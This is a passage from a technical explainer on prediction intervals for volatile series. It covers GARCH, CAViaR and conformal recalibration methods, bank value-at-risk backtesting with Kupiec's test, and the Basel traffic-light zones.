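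The last column shows why counting misses is not enough to check coverage. Without a volatility model, the extreme-value tail had close to the expected number of misses at the 0.99 level, but they tended to come several in a row in periods of stress, such as the weeks around the 1987 crash.

The two-step method does not seem to depend heavily on GARCH being the true model. *Predicting tail-related risk measures* (2008) applied it to several kinds of series that do not follow GARCH and found that it generally still forecast very well.

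### CAViaR

A forecaster can also skip the variance and model the quantile directly. Engle and Manganelli's CAViaR (conditional autoregressive value at risk), published in 2004, does this with a recursion for the limit itself. In one of its simplest forms,

tomorrow's limit = a + b × |today's movement| + c × today's limit.

For example, with a = 0.11, b = 0.30 and c = 0.85, a limit of 2.33 rises to 2.99 after a movement of size 3. The forecaster fits the three coefficients as in quantile regression. Another form has separate coefficients for gains and losses, so a loss can raise the limit more than an equal gain.

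CAViaR needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, and the limit need not move in proportion to the standard deviation. But the fit depends mostly on the few observations near or beyond the limit. A record of 1,000 days has only about ten losses beyond the 0.99 quantile from which to estimate three coefficients. The earlier rule of nearly half an extra miss per parameter, though only a rough guide for a time series, would give 11 or 12 misses per 1,000 new forecasts instead of ten.

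### Lag, noise and longer horizons

All these methods widen the interval only after larger movements have occurred, so it is too narrow on the first day of higher volatility. Suppose the true standard deviation jumps from 1 to 3 and stays there, and the forecaster uses the GARCH recursion above with normal errors. On the first day, the 99% interval is still ±2.58 and misses with probability 39%. If each day's movement has the typical size of 3, the probability falls to 17% on the second day, 9% on the third and 6% on the fourth. It then settles at about 2% rather than 1%, because the recursion keeps pulling the variance back towards its old average.

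A larger b would shorten the lag but make the forecasts noisier, because one day's squared movement is a poor measure of that day's variance. The same recursion would give fluctuating estimates of the standard deviation, with a typical error of about 21%, even for a series whose standard deviation is always 1. In the earlier calculation, an error of 20% was enough to double the miss rate of a 99% interval.

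With b = 0.05 and c = 0.90, the typical error in the steady series would be only about 8%, and the 99% interval would miss about 1.2% of the time. After the jump, though, its probability of missing on the second day would be 31% instead of 17%. Fitting the model to data balances the two errors but removes neither. Better measurements of volatility can reduce both. In *Realizing the extremes*, Bee, Dupuis and Trapin (2015) estimate volatility from prices recorded within the day before they fit an extreme-value tail.

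Longer horizons add another source of error. Regulators have required banks to forecast losses over ten days, and Berkowitz and colleagues report that banks typically multiply the one-day VaR by the square root of ten. That is correct if the daily movements are independent and normal with a constant spread. When volatility changes, the rule treats current volatility as lasting all ten days. If the GARCH variance is 0.5 tomorrow and its long-run average is 1, the expected variances over the next ten days add up to 6.0. The square-root rule gives 5.0, so its standard deviation is about 9% too small.

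The ten-day total also has a heavier tail than a normal distribution, because a shock on the first day increases the spread on every later day. McNeil and Frey allow for this by simulation. They draw a standardized error from past ones, using the fitted tail for extreme draws, and multiply it by the current standard deviation. They then update the variance with the resulting movement and repeat this for each day of the horizon. A thousand such paths give a distribution of ten-day losses.

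Across the five series, the ten-day forecasts at the 0.99 level should have missed about 243 times. The simulated forecasts missed 266 times and the square-root rule 426 times. The rule did worst on the Standard & Poor's index, with 206 misses where 74 were expected. For gold, it missed less often than expected. The ten-day periods overlap, so the misses are not independent and the totals are less precise than they look.

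### Coverage on 90 stocks

Financial crises are the hardest test for these methods. Barigozzi and Hallin (2019), in *Generalized Dynamic Factor Models and Volatilities*, forecast the daily returns of 90 large American stocks from January 2006 to September 2013, a period that includes the financial crisis. They compared fitting a separate GARCH model to each stock with using a dynamic factor model, which separates market-wide shocks from stock-specific ones and uses all 90 stocks to forecast each one's volatility. Both methods take their multiples from quantiles of past standardized errors, so neither assumes a normal distribution.

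The table shows how often returns fell beyond each end of the interval, averaged over the 90 stocks, when the quantiles came from the last 252 errors. The factor model results use one of the settings that the paper recommends for the higher nominal levels.

| Nominal level | Nominal misses at each end | Factor model, below | Factor model, above | GARCH, below | GARCH, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
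| 68% | 16% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 16.5% | 15.7% |
| 80% | 10% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| 90% | 5% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.72% | 0.77% | 0.69% | 0.60% |

Both methods' 90% intervals had close to nominal coverage. The 99% intervals missed 1.5 times as often as they should for the factor model and 1.3 times as often for GARCH. At every level, more of GARCH's misses fell below the interval than above it, whereas the factor model's misses were split nearly evenly.

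Much of the excess misses at 99% seem to come from using too few errors. When the GARCH method used only the last 126 errors, its 99% intervals missed 1.66% of the time. The limits are then the smallest and largest errors, and the ranking argument gives an expected miss rate of 2/127, or 1.6%. The miss rate fell to 1.22% with 504 errors and to 1.03% with the whole record, which ran to several thousand days by the end. This is better evidence than most that forecasters can avoid under-coverage at the 99% level on volatile series, even over a period with a major crisis.

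But the figures are averages over stocks and almost eight years. Barigozzi and Hallin found the lowest coverage mainly among financial companies, including the insurer AIG, Bank of America and Citigroup. The crisis hit these companies hardest. Intervals for steadier companies such as McDonald's and Exxon Mobil were too wide, which raised the average coverage. There was also strong evidence that AIG's misses clustered in time.

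The paper concludes that the factor model generally beats GARCH. The support for this is strongest at the 90% level, where a paired comparison over the same days favoured the factor model for 46% of stocks and GARCH for 12%. That comparison favours whichever model's intervals cover more often, and the factor model's intervals were about 2% wider on average. At the 99% level, GARCH's coverage was closer to nominal than the factor model's in the same setting, for every length of error record.

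### Banks that missed too seldom

Extreme quantile forecasts do not always under-cover on average. Berkowitz and O'Brien's *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2001, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002) examined the 99% VaR forecasts that six large American banks actually used from January 1998 to March 2000. Each bank's forecasts should have missed about five times in 500 trading days, but only one bank had more than three misses, and one had none. The average miss rate was below 0.5%. At four banks, the average VaR was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days.

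Part of the caution was unintentional, because the reported trading results included fee income that the VaR models left out. The banks also had reason to be cautious because of the supervisors' asymmetric penalties, which Manganelli (2001) points to in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* and which presumably punish a bank for too many misses but not for too few.

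The caution did not protect the banks when volatility rose. Almost all the misses came between August and October 1998, after Russia's default. They were also large, with the average loss beyond the VaR about equal to the average VaR at two banks and more than three times as big at another. The two-spread example gives the same pattern if its fixed interval is made wider, with too few misses overall and nearly all of them in the turbulent period.

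For comparison, Berkowitz and O'Brien fitted a GARCH model with normal errors to each bank's daily profits and losses. The model had no information about the bank's positions, which the bank's own system tracked in great detail. Yet the GARCH forecasts missed about 1% of the time on average, the intended rate, and at five of the six banks the average GARCH limit was lower than the bank's own. The first 165 forecasts used parameters fitted to those same days, so the results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy.

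The difference was clearest in the 1998 turmoil. At four of the five banks that had misses, the GARCH limits were 80% to 250% higher than in the previous three months, while the banks' own limits ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher. The GARCH misses still clustered somewhat, because volatility rose faster than the model's forecasts of it.

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found that banks' value-at-risk forecasts were highly conservative before the financial crisis, but that losses exceeded them too often, and in clusters, during it. Of the forecasts the paper compared, GARCH forecasts based on the banks' trading revenues were the most accurate during the crisis.

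## Recalibrating intervals on past forecast errors

Recalibration compares a model's past forecasts with the actual outcomes and uses the errors to adjust the next interval. Unlike GARCH and CAViaR, which improve the model that produces the interval, recalibration doesn't change the model, so it works with any forecaster, including a neural network too complicated to inspect.

### Split conformal prediction

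Lee and Scholtes's intervals from out-of-sample errors already follow this idea. Split conformal prediction adds a small correction for the number of errors, which brings a guarantee. For nominal level 1 − α, the steps are:

1. Fit the model to one part of the record.
2. Use it to forecast the n observations in the other part, the calibration set, and record the absolute size of each error. These are the scores.
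3. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up to a whole number k.
4. Find the k-th smallest score, q.
5. Issue the new forecast plus and minus q.

With 199 calibration days at the 99% level, k is 198, so q is the second-largest error. If that error is 58, the bakery's interval is 120 ± 58 loaves.

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, prove coverage of at least 1 − α for a broader version of this method, and of at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when no two scores are equal. Both bounds follow from the ranking argument used earlier, that the new score is equally likely to take any place among the old ones. This argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model. A bad model has large errors and so gets wide intervals, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

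Recalibration relies on the data being exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Volatile series violate this condition because turbulent days come in runs. If the calibration set comes from a calm period and the standard deviation then doubles, a 99% interval misses on about one day in five, however carefully the forecaster chose k. Mai and Kang's enrolment intervals, calibrated before Vietnam's admissions reform, failed in much the same way.

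Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee applies only to marginal coverage. For the earlier bakery with one turbulent day in ten, a large calibration set would again give the fixed interval of ±49 loaves, which is too narrow on the turbulent days.

### Scores for intervals that already vary

Romano and colleagues designed conformalized quantile regression for forecasters whose intervals already widen and narrow with conditions. The forecaster fits a lower quantile forecast L and an upper one U on the first part of the record, and scores each calibration observation y by

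score = max(L − y, y − U).

The score is the distance from y to the nearer limit of the interval, positive if y fell outside and negative if it fell inside. If the interval was 90 to 140 loaves, the score is 7 for a demand of 147 and −10 for a demand of 130. The forecaster finds the k-th smallest score as before and moves both limits outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative.

In a simulation with 90% intervals on data whose spread varied, conformalized quantile regression and plain split conformal prediction both covered about 91% of outcomes. Their intervals had average lengths of 1.99 and 2.91, respectively.

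The correction is the same number of loaves every day, so if the original intervals are too narrow in proportion to volatility, it is too small on turbulent days and too large on calm ones. Suppose the bakery's model issues ±13 on calm days and ±39 on turbulent ones, half the correct widths at the 99% level. A correction of about 16 loaves restores 99% coverage overall, but demand then falls outside the interval on 0.4% of calm days and 7% of turbulent ones. Dividing each error by that day's forecast spread before ranking would avoid the problem here, because the correction would then be a multiple of the spread. This is nearly the same as filtered historical simulation.

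The guarantee also doesn't cover how the misses are split between the two sides. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) points out that this matters for banks. Fantazzini had proposed using the lower limit of a two-sided conformal interval for returns as the VaR, but the guarantee for the whole interval does not carry over to the lower limit alone. Romano and colleagues offer a version that corrects each limit separately with its own scores, but it needs more data. For finite limits, a 99% interval with 0.5% on each side needs 199 calibration errors, compared with 99 for the single-score version.

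### Too few errors for an extreme level

If n is below 1/α − 1, then k is larger than n, so no kth score exists. The method then makes the interval infinitely wide, which meets the coverage guarantee but is useless. The interval is infinite with fewer than 99 errors at the 99% level, fewer than 999 at 99.9% and fewer than 9,999 at 99.99%.

Having just enough errors is not much better. The 99% is an average over calibration sets, as with the empirical quantiles discussed earlier, and about one in seven sets of 99 errors (0.98 to the power 99) gives coverage below 98%. The table uses the beta distribution from Pasche and colleagues to show how that risk falls as the calibration set grows.

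| Calibration errors | Score that sets the 99% interval | Probability that the true miss rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | Largest | 14% |
| 199 | 2nd largest | 9% |
| 499 | 5th largest | 3% |
| 999 | 10th largest | 0.5% |

A forecaster who distrusts old errors can give them less weight. Weighted conformal prediction weights each past error between 0 and 1, based on how similar its circumstances are to tomorrow's, and takes a weighted quantile of the errors. The sum of the weights replaces n, so the interval is infinite whenever that sum is below 1/α − 1.

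This limits how quickly the weights on old errors can shrink. If each error's weight shrinks by 1% a day, the weights over an endless record add up to 99, exactly the minimum for a 99% interval. If they shrink by 2% a day, they add up to 49, and the 99% interval is infinite however long the record is. So a forecaster who lets errors lose half their weight within a month cannot get a finite 99% interval with this method.

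### Extreme conformal prediction

Pasche and colleagues get finite intervals at these levels by fitting a generalized Pareto tail to the scores. For an upper limit, the steps are:

1. Fit an extreme quantile regression model on the first part of the record and forecast the quantile at level 1 − α.
2. Score each calibration observation by how far it lies above that forecast (negative if below).
3. Fit the tail to the scores above a high threshold, such as their 0.95 quantile.
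4. Calculate a confidence interval for an extreme quantile of the scores, and add its upper end to the forecast.

In step 4, let the quantile of the scores have level 1 − α₁ and its confidence interval have level 1 − α₂. A new score stays below the interval's upper end if the upper end is above the true quantile and the score is below that quantile. The first event depends only on the calibration data and the second only on the new observation, so their probabilities multiply when the data are independent. Coverage is therefore at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂), and the forecaster chooses the two levels so that this product equals 1 − α. For a 99.9% limit, setting the two levels equal gives a 99.95% confidence interval for the 0.9995 quantile.

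The rule is cautious because it does not count the many cases in which only one of the two conditions holds and the limit covers anyway. The proof also requires the confidence interval to have its stated coverage. Engelke and colleagues describe the resulting coverage as asymptotic and dependent on assumptions, which is weaker than the exact guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction.

Pasche and colleagues simulated calibration sets of 1,000 to 10,000 observations and tested nominal levels from 99.9% to 99.999%, repeating each combination 100 times. The ordinary conformal interval was infinite for most combinations. The researchers tried three kinds of confidence interval, and the profile-likelihood interval, which allows for asymmetric uncertainty, was the most cautious. With heavy-tailed noise and the true quantiles as the starting forecast, its coverage reached the nominal level in every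 setting. With a neural network's forecasts, it fell slightly short only at 99.999% with the largest calibration set. The other two fell slightly short at the highest levels.

All three methods still had enough coverage on average when they started from a badly chosen linear model. They over-covered with normal noise, and with heavy-tailed noise they over-covered at the less extreme levels. The profile likelihood calculation failed numerically in 85% of repetitions with 1,000 forecast errors at the 99.999% level, although a slightly different threshold often fixed it.

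They then forecast the daily flow of the Aare at Bern, with ten years of calibration data and 38 years of test data. Because floods there are seasonal, they gave most weight to errors from the same time of year. Ordinary conformal correction worked at the two lowest coverage levels, gave worse coverage than the original forecasts did at the next few, and produced infinite intervals at the two highest. The extreme version met the target at every level above 95%, for every starting model.

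On the same data, the ordinary method still gave infinite 99.9% intervals when calibrated on five years, about 1,826 days, because weighting makes most days count for less than a full day. The seasonal weights, scaled to run from 0 to 1, add up to about half the number of days, or 913, which is below the 999 needed.

The river results are encouraging, but the study did not test the method against a marked shift in the distribution. It left out the years after 1999 because such a shift had occurred. The test period was also too short to assess the 99.99% level well.

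### Adaptive conformal inference

The methods so far calibrate once. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update after every forecast instead. They keep a working miss rate a, which starts at the nominal α, and build each interval as if a were the target. After each observation,

new a = a + γ × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the observation fell outside the interval and 0 if not, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers a and so widens the next interval. A covered observation raises a slightly. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005.

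That step is large at the 99% level. Starting at a = 0.01, one miss lowers a to 0.00505 and a second lowers it to 0.0001, which corresponds to a nominal level of 99.99%. With a few hundred past errors, the largest one then sets the width of the interval. A third miss pushes a below zero, and the interval becomes infinite. Each covered day raises a by only 0.00005, so the interval stays infinite for 97 days.

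Gibbs and Candès ran their tests at the 90% level, where it would take 23 misses in a row to reach an infinite interval. They forecast the squared daily returns of 12 stocks with a GARCH model refitted to the last 1,250 days. Intervals with a fixed working level had long stretches of poor coverage on some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. With updating, coverage over 500-day stretches strayed no further from 90% than it would by chance if misses were independent. This is good evidence for updating at 90%, but the same comparison would be much less informative at 99%, where only five misses are expected in 500 days.

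### Quantile tracking

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, update the width of the interval directly. If q is the current half-width and η the step,

new q = q + η × (miss − α).

This update is a gradient step on the pinball loss, with step size η. At the 99% level, a miss widens each side of the interval by 0.99η and a covered day narrows it by 0.01η, so 99 covered days undo one miss. The update cannot produce infinite intervals. On Amazon's share price from 2006 to 2014, both updating methods kept coverage very close to 90% with large step sizes, but adaptive conformal inference did so by frequently issuing infinite intervals.

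For a given η, the rule takes the same step whether the interval misses by one loaf or 100. But by default, Angelopoulos and colleagues set η to a tenth of the highest recent score, so a very large miss increases the later steps. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes a version that scales the step to the gap between the highest and lowest recent scores.

Suppose the bakery's standard deviation triples from 20 loaves to 60 while the 99% interval is ±52 and η is 6 loaves. The miss rate is 39% on the first day and, by an average-path calculation, takes about six weeks to fall to 10%. If the large errors double η to 12, it takes about half as long. In the earlier example of a tripled standard deviation, GARCH brought the miss rate down to 6% by the fourth day because its recursion uses the size of each movement.

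Angelopoulos and colleagues add a term that grows with the accumulated excess of misses, along with a second model that forecasts the scores. In their example, official 80% intervals for COVID-19 deaths in California missed in eight of ten weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21. Their method's intervals missed in three of those weeks, using a second model that could learn from errors in other states. When the scores have no predictable pattern, however, the second model only adds noise.

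### What the long-run guarantee covers

Both updating methods come with a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. Over T forecasts, the miss rate of adaptive conformal inference differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT),

where a₁ is the starting value of a. For α = 0.01 and γ = 0.005 this is 199/T. Over 1,000 forecasts, where 10 misses are expected, the guarantee therefore allows as many as 209. It takes 19,900 forecasts, about 80 years of trading days, before the bound falls to one percentage point. The corresponding bound for quantile tracking with a fixed step is (b + η)/(ηT), where b is the largest possible score. If η is a tenth of b, this is 11/T, or at most 21 misses in 1,000 forecasts.

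These are worst cases, and actual results are usually much closer to nominal. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that guaranteeing coverage on a particular day without assumptions would require infinite intervals. The long-run guarantee also doesn't limit the width of the intervals or the timing of the misses. A forecaster who issued infinite intervals on 99 of every 100 days and an empty one on the other would meet a 99% target exactly. The follow-up paper *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, under weaker assumptions than the 2021 work needed.

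Misses that cluster in turbulent periods are also a practical problem. Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, forecast the daily gap between the highest and lowest price of 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large American stocks from 2012 to 2025. They used adaptive conformal inference with the latest 250 errors and a nominal level of 90%. Overall coverage was 90.0% in both groups. On the 156 days when the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, had been 30 or higher the day before, coverage fell to 75.8% for the funds and 77.6% for the stocks, so misses were more than twice as frequent as the nominal 10%.

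The under-coverage arose partly because the recalibration discarded older errors. When turbulence returned after a calm spell, fewer than a tenth of the 250 stored errors came from turbulent days. Han and Lin tried several ways of keeping older errors, and the table shows the results for the 156 days.

| Errors used for calibration | Coverage, funds | Coverage, stocks | Width for funds, relative to the first row |
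|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 250 | 75.8% | 77.6% | 1.00 |
| Recent errors plus a random sample of older ones | 77.1% | 79.2% | 1.05 |
| Recent errors plus a limited store from days with similar VIX | 84.8% | 86.2% | 1.32 |
| Recent errors plus all older ones from days with similar VIX | 90.1% | 90.9% | 1.62 |

Old errors helped when they came from similar conditions, but a random sample of them barely helped. The 156 days belong to a small number of episodes, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. For the funds, the 95% confidence interval for the coverage gap between turbulent and other days is 4 to 28 percentage points. The advantage of the limited store was largest in the first five days of each episode and shrank as the recent errors came to reflect the turbulent conditions.

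### Foundation models

The same problem arises with the newest forecasters, time-series foundation models. These are large neural networks trained on a wide variety of series, and they can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, tested small public versions of three of them: Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5. The data were daily bike rentals in Washington, electricity demand in New York State, the flow of the Colorado River, and nitrogen dioxide levels in Pasadena. Each model used the last 256 observations to forecast the next 16 days.

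The main tests use 80% intervals because the models output only the nine deciles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. For forecasts one to four days ahead, average coverage was between 72% and 82%, and in most cases close to 80%. For bike rentals it was between 78% and 80%, but it fell below 60% in some stretches of 100 forecasts. If each forecast had an independent 20% chance of missing, coverage over 100 forecasts would have a standard deviation of four percentage points, so a drop of 20 points is far too large to be chance. These stretches came in summer, when demand is high and the errors are large.

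Cho and Matteson correct the intervals with GARCH. For each horizon, they

1. reduce the model's nine deciles to one standard deviation, by fitting a normal distribution to them;
2. divide each of the last 256 forecast errors by the standard deviation reported for it;
3. fit several GARCH variants to these ratios, with normal or skewed heavy-tailed errors, and keep the one with the best coverage on the latest fifth of them;
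4. multiply the model's next standard deviation by the GARCH forecast and by the quantiles of the fitted error distribution.

They also prove that if the spread jumps enough, and the first error after the jump is of typical size for the new spread, the GARCH interval is closer to the right width on the next day than the quantile tracking interval. The proof covers only that day and this kind of shock.

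Their main measure is the typical (root mean square) distance between the coverage of each 100-forecast stretch and the nominal level. The table gives it in percentage points for 80% intervals one to four days ahead, averaged over the three models. Chance alone would produce a distance of about 4 points.

| Series | Model's own intervals | Adaptive conformal inference | Quantile tracking | GARCH correction |
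|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 7.8 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| Colorado River | 10.1 | 19.5 | 18.5 | 6.1 |
| Electricity demand | 8.8 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 5.2 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 8.1 | 15.6 | 9.9 | 6.4 |

The GARCH correction came close to the level of chance. Both conformal methods brought average coverage nearer to 80% where the model had fallen short, but coverage was less stable than with the model's own intervals. The same was true of two more elaborate conformal methods, EnbPI and SPCI, probably because these methods based their widths on past errors and discarded the model's own estimates of which days were uncertain.

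The comparison probably somewhat understates how well quantile tracking can do, because Cho and Matteson set its step to only 0.05 times the average absolute error. For normal errors, that is about a seventh of the default that Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend. When Cho and Matteson doubled the step, quantile tracking matched the GARCH correction on nitrogen dioxide at short horizons and beat it at longer ones. On the other three series, the correction still did better at short horizons.

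Cho and Matteson also report 90% and 95% intervals, but only for the recalibrated versions. The next table shows averages over all four series and three models, again for forecasts one to four days ahead.

| Nominal level | Miss rate, GARCH correction | Miss rate, adaptive conformal inference | Local error, GARCH correction | Local error, adaptive conformal inference | Local error from chance alone |
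|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19.7% | 20.4% | 5.7 | 15.3 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 4.6 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 3.9 | 6.0 | 2.2 |

As the nominal level rises, the GARCH correction goes from missing as often as it should to missing 1.4 times as often. Its coverage remains more stable than that of adaptive conformal inference, but by a smaller margin. At the 95% level, its average coverage ranged from 88% to 94% across series, models and horizons. The trade-off between width and coverage is clearest for the river series. With Chronos forecasts one to four days ahead, the typical 95% interval from the GARCH correction was less than a third as wide as the one from adaptive conformal inference, but it covered 91% of outcomes instead of 95%. Cho and Matteson attribute the weaker results at high levels and long horizons to the assumed error distribution, which matters more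 in the tails, and to GARCH forecasts returning quickly to their long-run average.

These tests use lower levels than a bank or a water authority needs. So do those of Gibbs and Candès, Angelopoulos and colleagues, and Han and Lin, which all use 80% or 90%. Pasche and colleagues tested much more extreme levels, but only on exchangeable simulated data and data from one river.

### Extreme quantiles from deciles

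If a model reports only deciles, a forecaster has to extrapolate to get a 99% interval, and the result depends on the assumed tail. The 0.995 quantile lies 2.0 times as far from the median as the 0.90 quantile for a normal distribution, but 3.0 times as far for Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. A forecaster who assumes normal errors when they follow that t distribution gets a "99%" interval that misses 3.7% of the time. The same mistake at the 99.9% level gives a miss rate of 1.7%, 17 times the nominal rate, even if the deciles are exact.

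Past forecast errors can replace part of the assumption about the tail's shape. Conformalized quantile regression accepts any starting interval, so a forecaster can begin with the model's 80% interval and use scores computed from past errors to widen it to 99%. With a window of 256 errors, the second-largest score sets the amount of widening, which depends little on whether the day ahead is calm or turbulent. At 99.9%, the window is too short to give a finite interval, so the forecaster has to assume a tail shape again.

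## Testing the number of misses

The bakery's 99% intervals should have missed on about 5 of 500 days, but they missed on 10. Bad intervals or bad luck could explain the excess. To judge which, a checker works out how many misses could occur by chance if the intervals were right.

### What chance alone produces

Suppose every interval misses with exactly the promised probability α, and the misses are independent. The probability of x misses in T forecasts is then binomial:

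P(x) = T! / (x! (T − x)!) × α^x × (1 − α)^(T − x).

Over a trading year of 250 days at α = 1%, the expected number of misses is 2.5. The probability of no misses is 0.99^250, or 8.1%.

| Misses in 250 days | Probability of exactly this many | Probability of this many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 71.4% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 45.7% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 24.2% |
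| 5 | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| 6 | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| 7 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The exact binomial test for under-coverage uses the last column. It rejects the nominal level if the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is below 5%. With 250 forecasts, it rejects at six or more misses. For the baker's 500 days, ten or more misses have a probability of about 3%, so the test narrowly rejects the nominal level for those intervals too.

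The same test can't detect overly cautious forecasts in one year of data, because even a perfect forecaster has no misses in 8.1% of years. It also assumes that misses are independent. Clustered misses make the count more variable than the binomial distribution predicts.

### Kupiec's likelihood-ratio test

The test that the literature on bank risk cites most often comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares how probable the observed count is under two miss rates, the promised rate α and the observed rate p̂ = x/T. The statistic is

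LR = 2 × [ x × ln(p̂/α) + (T − x) × ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − α)) ].

The test statistic is zero when the observed miss rate equals the nominal rate and grows as the two move apart. If the intervals are correct and the sample is large, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

For five misses in 250 days, p̂ is 0.02. The first term is 5 × ln 2 = 3.47 and the second is 245 × ln(0.98/0.99) = −2.49. Doubling their sum of 0.98 gives a statistic of 1.96, so the test does not reject, although the forecaster missed at twice the promised 1% rate. At a fixed observed rate, the statistic grows in proportion to T. The baker's 10 misses in 500 give 3.91, just above the threshold, and 20 in 1,000 would give 7.8.

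The chi-square threshold is only approximate when misses are few, and Lopez warns in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* that it may be inappropriate in small samples. Over 250 days, six misses give a statistic of 3.55 and seven give 5.50, so the test rejects a forecaster with seven or more. It also rejects one with no misses, for which the statistic is 5.03 (counting 0 × ln 0 as zero). An accurate forecaster has no misses 8.1% of the time and seven or more 1.4% of the time, so it fails the test 9.5% of the time, almost twice the intended 5%.

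### How often a bad forecaster passes

Tests that count rare misses have low power, meaning a low probability of rejecting a forecaster who is wrong.

A forecaster whose 99% limits have a true miss rate of 2% has a 76% chance of six or fewer misses in 250 days, and so usually passes Kupiec's test. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) reports Kupiec's result for a forecaster with a true miss rate of 3%. With a threshold of eight misses in a year, the test catches this forecaster only 65% of the time, and with two years of data about 90%. The one-year figure may be too high, because the binomial distribution for 255 days gives 65% for a threshold of seven misses and only about 50% for a threshold of eight.

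Kupiec's test rarely detects smaller errors. Lopez notes that its power is generally no more than 10% when the true miss rate differs from the promised one by only a tenth, even with 500 days of data. In *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (1998), he simulated returns from a GARCH process and tested several wrong models on 250 days each. The test rejected historical simulation 23% of the time and a normal distribution with the right average variance but constant volatility 21% of the time. The highest rejection rate, 82%, was for a model with limits so wide that most simulated years had no misses.

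How many forecasts would be enough? Suppose the test is one-sided at the 5% level. It rejects when the count exceeds its expected value under α by 1.645 standard deviations, that is, when

x > Tα + 1.645 × √(Tα(1 − α)).

If the true miss rate is p, the count averages Tp, with a standard deviation of √(Tp(1 − p)). To reject 80% of the time, the test needs its threshold to lie 0.84 of those standard deviations below Tp. Setting the two expressions for the threshold equal and solving for T gives

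√T = [1.645 × √(α(1 − α)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))] / (p − α).

For α = 1% and p = 2%, the numerator is 0.164 + 0.118 = 0.282. Dividing by 0.01 and squaring gives about 790 forecasts, more than three years of trading days. The exact binomial test needs about 900, because misses come in whole numbers, which usually keeps its actual false-alarm rate below 5%.

| Promised miss rate | True miss rate | Forecasts needed | Years of daily trading |
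|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 150 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 3% | 240 | 1 |
| 1% | 2% | 790 | 3 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2,830 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,030 | 32 |

In the three rows where the true miss rate is double the promised one, detecting the difference takes enough forecasts for a correct forecaster to expect about eight misses. This is a useful rule of thumb for any series. A water authority that records one maximum a year would need about 800 years of data to find out that its "100-year" level is really a 50-year level.

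A forecaster with many series can pool them, which is how the studies described earlier reached firm conclusions. In McNeil and Frey's pooled test, the number of misses for GARCH with normal errors at the 0.99 level was nearly eight standard deviations above the expected number. But pooled misses are rarely independent. If fifty shops all run out of bread on the same hot day, those misses provide much less information than fifty independent ones would.

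### An interval for the miss rate

Because the test has so little power, failing to reject is weak evidence that coverage is correct. For example, five misses in 250 days do not lead to rejection, yet that count has a probability of 17.7% if the true miss rate is 2% and only 6.7% if it is the promised 1%. Here the data suggest that the interval under-covers, even though the test does not reject it.

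Reporting the range of true miss rates consistent with the count is more informative. The exact 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval contains every miss rate that an exact binomial test would not reject at the 2.5% level on either side.

| Misses | Forecasts | Observed miss rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0% | 0% to 1.5% |
| 5 | 250 | 2% | 0.65% to 4.6% |
| 10 | 500 | 2% | 0.96% to 3.6% |
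| 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2% | 1.5% to 2.6% |

The second row shows how little one year of data can establish, since the true miss rate could be anywhere from two-thirds of the promised 1% to more than four times that 1%. The baker's interval in the third row just includes 1%, although the earlier test rejected that rate, because the interval is two-sided and the test was one-sided. The evidence is almost the same in both calculations, which is easier to see from the interval than from a verdict that changes from "rejected" to "not rejected".

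### The Basel zones

Bank supervisors have to act on a single year's count of misses anyway. Since 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, has sorted these counts into three coloured zones. A bank that calculates its own capital requirement for trading losses must compare its one-day 99% VaR with the results of the last 250 trading days. The Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out the current rule, and the version on its website in August 2026 took effect on 1 January 2023. The middle zone, long known as yellow, is now officially amber.

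| Zone | Misses in 250 days | Multiplier on the capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 for five misses, 1.76 for six, 1.83 for seven, 1.88 for eight and 1.92 for nine |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

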